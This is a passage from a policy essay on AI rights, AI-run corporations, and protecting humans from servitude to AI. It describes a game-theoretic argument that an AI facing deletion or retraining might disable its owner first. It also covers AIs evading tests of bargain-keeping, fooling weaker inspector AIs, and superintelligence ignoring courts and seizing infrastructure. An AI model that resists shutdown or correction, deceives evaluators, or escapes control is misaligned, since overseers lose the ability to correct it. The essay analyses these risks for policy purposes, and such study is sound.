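*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts with a capable AI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The owner can legally delete or retrain it, and has good reason to, because an AI that shares 40% of the owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%. A deleted AI can't pursue its goals, so the AI has a reason to disable the owner first, along with anyone who would side with the owner.

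They describe this as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disable the other permanently, or leaves the other alone.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, just as each of the two countries was tempted to automate freely. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

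Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a law protecting the AI from deletion and other bad treatment would be enough if its owner could keep using its labour. Suppose such a law gave the AI a payoff of 1,500 for obeying and left humans with 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 for the AI to obey. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise to give up so much.

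Trade benefits both sides. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer cure. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AIs couldn't simply sign a peace contract, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. They rely instead on billions of ordinary deals that courts can enforce, since an attack would sacrifice the gains from all future deals.

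In the game above, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 2,000 more than mutual peace, so future trade has to be worth more than 2,000 to each side. If it is worth 4,000, mutual peace yields 7,000 and attacking a peaceful opponent still yields 5,000. But a side that expects an attack is still better off attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of zero. Peace is therefore the better choice if each side thinks the other's chance of attacking is below two-thirds. If trade is worth only 2,500, that chance has to be below one-third.

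Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein think law can help even when people and AI systems are able to break it, because a well-known rule lets each side know what to expect from the other.

### When human control counts as an attack

In Salib and Goldstein's game, retraining an AI or keeping it under total control counts as an attack. Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy might therefore provoke an AI to strike first.

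Salib and Goldstein's remedy has the opposite problem, because an AI that can own property and make contracts could itself become the courier's employer, which is one of the conditions for servitude. It could live peacefully with humans and still end up owning nearly everything, for instance by saving more than they do.

The two proposals partly apply to different times. Salib and Goldstein say banning dangerous, misaligned AI might be wise if it were feasible, and they ask what to do if such AI arrives anyway. They also say their game doesn't apply to systems humans can reliably control, including today's. A government could therefore refuse to let AIs own property for now and offer them that right later if control began to fail, but an AI might not trust an offer that humans made only when they were losing control.

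### Can states keep property away from AI?

An AI may not need a government's permission to hold money. Xu (2026) proposes in *The Agent Economy* that AI agents hold cryptocurrency, which requires only a pair of digital keys that software can generate for itself. The agents could then pay for their own computing power and electricity. The proposal is not evidence that many agents already do this.

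An AI also can't use a cryptocurrency wallet to become the legal owner of the courier's flat, because a land registry can require owners to be human. The AI could pay a person to hold the flat for it, but that person might keep it, and the AI couldn't sue.

A refusal to grant AI legal personhood could be harder to maintain if other jurisdictions allow it. Four American states have banned AI personhood, while Delaware is considering companies run by AI. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further and proposed a "non-human corporation", which could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that he also promised low taxes and no regulation of AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that Argentina could become an "AI-state", where non-human corporations govern the inhabitants. He compared it to Batavia, now Jakarta, which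 the Dutch East India Company ran to enrich itself.

Milei answered that personhood would make AI-run companies easier to fine, disable or dissolve. He is partly right, because a court can't collect a fine from something that owns nothing. But a fine deters an AI only if losing money interferes with its goals, and dissolving a company doesn't delete the software that ran it.

The Argentine bill may be less radical than Milei's announcement. According to Lopušek's Slovak blog post *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?*, the bill still requires a human administrator and keeps directors liable. If a later version dropped these requirements, the effects would spread beyond Argentina. Lidovky.cz's *V Argentině chtějí robotické „ne-lidské“ společnosti* points out that non-human companies could trade with foreign customers, who might never notice that they differ from ordinary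 ones.

The best evidence on this question would come from banks, company registries and firms that rent out computers. They could count the accounts and companies that no human can control, and governments could report how many of those they close.

### Would a contract bind a much stronger party?

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of "moderate power", which might win a war against humans but would risk losing. An AI that could reliably win might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Salib and Goldstein don't assume that every superintelligence would be that strong, because comparative advantage might keep human work valuable to it. But those gains can be as small as a penny an hour, and an AI wouldn't give up a profitable attack for that.

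They also mention that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war, and that countries that respect the economic rights of minorities tend to have less internal conflict. These patterns don't show that trade caused the peace. A more worrying precedent is that the United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them once it was strong enough to take their land.

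Researchers could gather some evidence on whether AI systems would keep a bargain by giving them chances to break one when they believe that nobody will find out, and repeating the tests as the systems become more capable. If more capable systems broke more bargains, that would count heavily against relying on contracts. Good results would be less informative, because a very capable system might recognise the test.

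### Would limited rights lead to wider ones?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately. A state could, for example, let an AI own enough property to pay for the harm it causes but not let it vote. Hoel expects AI systems to use any right they get to argue for more rights.

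The history of companies supports both views. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks lawyers could argue for AI personhood by analogy with the rights of business corporations. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argues that the most important effect of corporate rights has been to undermine the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Yet companies still can't vote in national elections, although they have been able to own property and sue people for more than four centuries.

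Even very broad AI rights might leave humans with some control. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has warned that giving AI rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", according to The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate*. Alexander and Simon (2026) disagree in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, arguing that American law could require an off-switch even for an AI with a right to exist, as long as the switch paused the system and saved its state instead of deleting it. This is plausible, since states already quarantine people who have done nothing wrong.

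The first jurisdictions to grant AIs limited rights will show whether courts extend those rights and whether AI-run companies fund campaigns to extend them. That evidence may come too late, because rights are much easier to grant than to take back. This is a reason to try to prevent servitude by denying AIs the right to own property while people can still enforce the denial.

### A human who answers for every AI-run company

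A state could require every AI-run company to have a named human who can stop the AI and who is personally liable for failing to. This rule would work whether or not the AI could own property. It would limit the standing an artificial person needs to become a master, because a human could always overrule the AI.

British law already requires every company to have at least one human director, and British banks must name a senior manager responsible for each important area. Infobae's *Corporaciones no humanas* (2026) argues that victims must be able to find out who decided, who supervised, who benefited, who could have prevented the harm and who has to repair it. Knowing who benefited matters because, as Lidovky.cz warns, shareholders could give an AI ambitious targets without limits and let it do things most human directors would refuse to do.

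The named human might know little about the company. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and she checks one a minute for eight hours, she sees fewer than 5% of them. She might also sign for hundreds of companies for a small fee. States that want registration fees would be tempted to allow this. A country could protect itself by applying its own rule to any company that employs people or owns land there, wherever the company is registered.

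### Offices that only humans may hold

Countries could also reserve offices such as judge, legislator, police chief and army officer for humans. The aim would be to keep people in positions where they can refuse an order, rather than to create jobs. If the courier ran away from an AI employer, human police officers might refuse to bring her back, which would help protect her ability to leave.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement isn't binding, and each country has reason to worry that the other will cheat, because an army whose officers take a minute to approve each strike might lose to one that strikes without approval.

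Reserving an office for humans also does little if the officeholder simply signs what an AI has written. Human judges would need enough time and independent advice to disagree with the AI, and enough job security to do so without being punished.

### The right to refuse and leave

The most direct protection against servitude is a legal right to leave. The United States banned debt bondage in 1867. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that presumed workers guilty of fraud if they took an advance and then quit without repaying it. Under a similar rule, a company could sue a courier for an unpaid van loan but couldn't make her keep working. The rule could apply whether the employer was a human, a company or an AI.

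The courier also needs a way to support herself after she leaves. If her expenses are 440 a week, a public payment of 440 would let her refuse any job, while a payment of 100 would only make her savings last longer. She would also need a home she could keep after resigning.

The law could give workers a right to a human manager, which would let them refuse to take orders from an AI. The European Union's data protection law already restricts important decisions about people made entirely by software, and often lets people ask for a human to review them. A right to a human manager would go much further. Employers might prefer applicants who gave up this right, so the law would have to make any agreement to give it up invalid.

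Competition between countries could weaken all these rights. A country that paid everyone enough to refuse work would need high taxes, and companies might move to a country whose workers could not refuse it. The right to emigrate would help the courier only if another country let her in.

### Shares in the machines

Owning shares in AI companies would also make it easier for people to leave a job. If the shares carry votes, they can help people keep control of the companies. Alaska's public fund, built from oil money, usually pays each resident one or two thousand dollars a year.

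Much larger payments are possible. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If capital earned 60% of that after replacing old equipment, and a public fund owned a fifth of the capital, the fund would earn $3.6 trillion, or about $10,600 for each resident. Most people couldn't live on that amount alone, but it could grow with the economy.

Shares in people's own names would be harder for a government to withhold than payments from a state fund. But poor people might sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to people who became very rich. A law could prevent this by letting people receive dividends but not sell the shares.

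Governments can buy shares or demand them in return for support, as the United States did when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A country that demanded too many shares might drive AI companies abroad. A country with no AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones, but its citizens would depend on foreign courts to respect their ownership.

### Taxing machines

Taxes on machines could pay for the courier's income, but a tax on using robots also makes human workers cheaper by comparison, so employers want more of them. This helps people who would otherwise have no work, but it preserves one of the conditions for servitude, which is that an AI has a use for human labour. The tax protects people from servitude only if the government spends the money on making them less dependent on their employers. A tax on profits or land would raise money without giving employers the same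 reason to prefer human workers.

South Korea took a small step towards a robot tax in 2017, when it decided to reduce a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Higher taxes would be harder for one country to maintain alone. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* of a "race to the bottom" in which countries that protect digital workers from exploitation lose out to countries that don't. The same could happen to countries that protect humans. If AI-run companies made 100 billion in profits in a country with a 30% tax, and 70% of those profits then moved abroad, the country would collect 9 billion. A 10% tax that drove no profits away would have raised 10 billion.

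International agreements can limit tax competition between countries, but powerful countries may demand exceptions. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. The United States later obtained an exemption from the main parts of the agreement for American companies, which include many of the leading AI companies. Taxes on land would be easier to enforce because owners can't move land abroad.

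### Laws that a superintelligence could ignore

All these measures depend on someone obeying the law. A court order to release the courier works only if the AI is disposed to obey or somebody can force it to, for example by cutting off its electricity. A superintelligence that controlled the power stations and the police could ignore the order. It could also stop paying dividends and taxes, and even if it kept paying, people would depend on it.

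Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI could regularly check whether other AI systems are safe. An AI that only inspects others might be easier to make trustworthy than one that runs companies, but people would still need to know they could trust it. If the inspector were much weaker than the systems it inspected, they might fool it.

Law is more useful before an AI becomes too strong to restrain. Until then, governments can decide which systems developers may build, and can require tests of whether a system accepts correction before it gets control of money, weapons or power stations. They can also keep those things under separate human control, so that one disobedient system doesn't get all of them at once.
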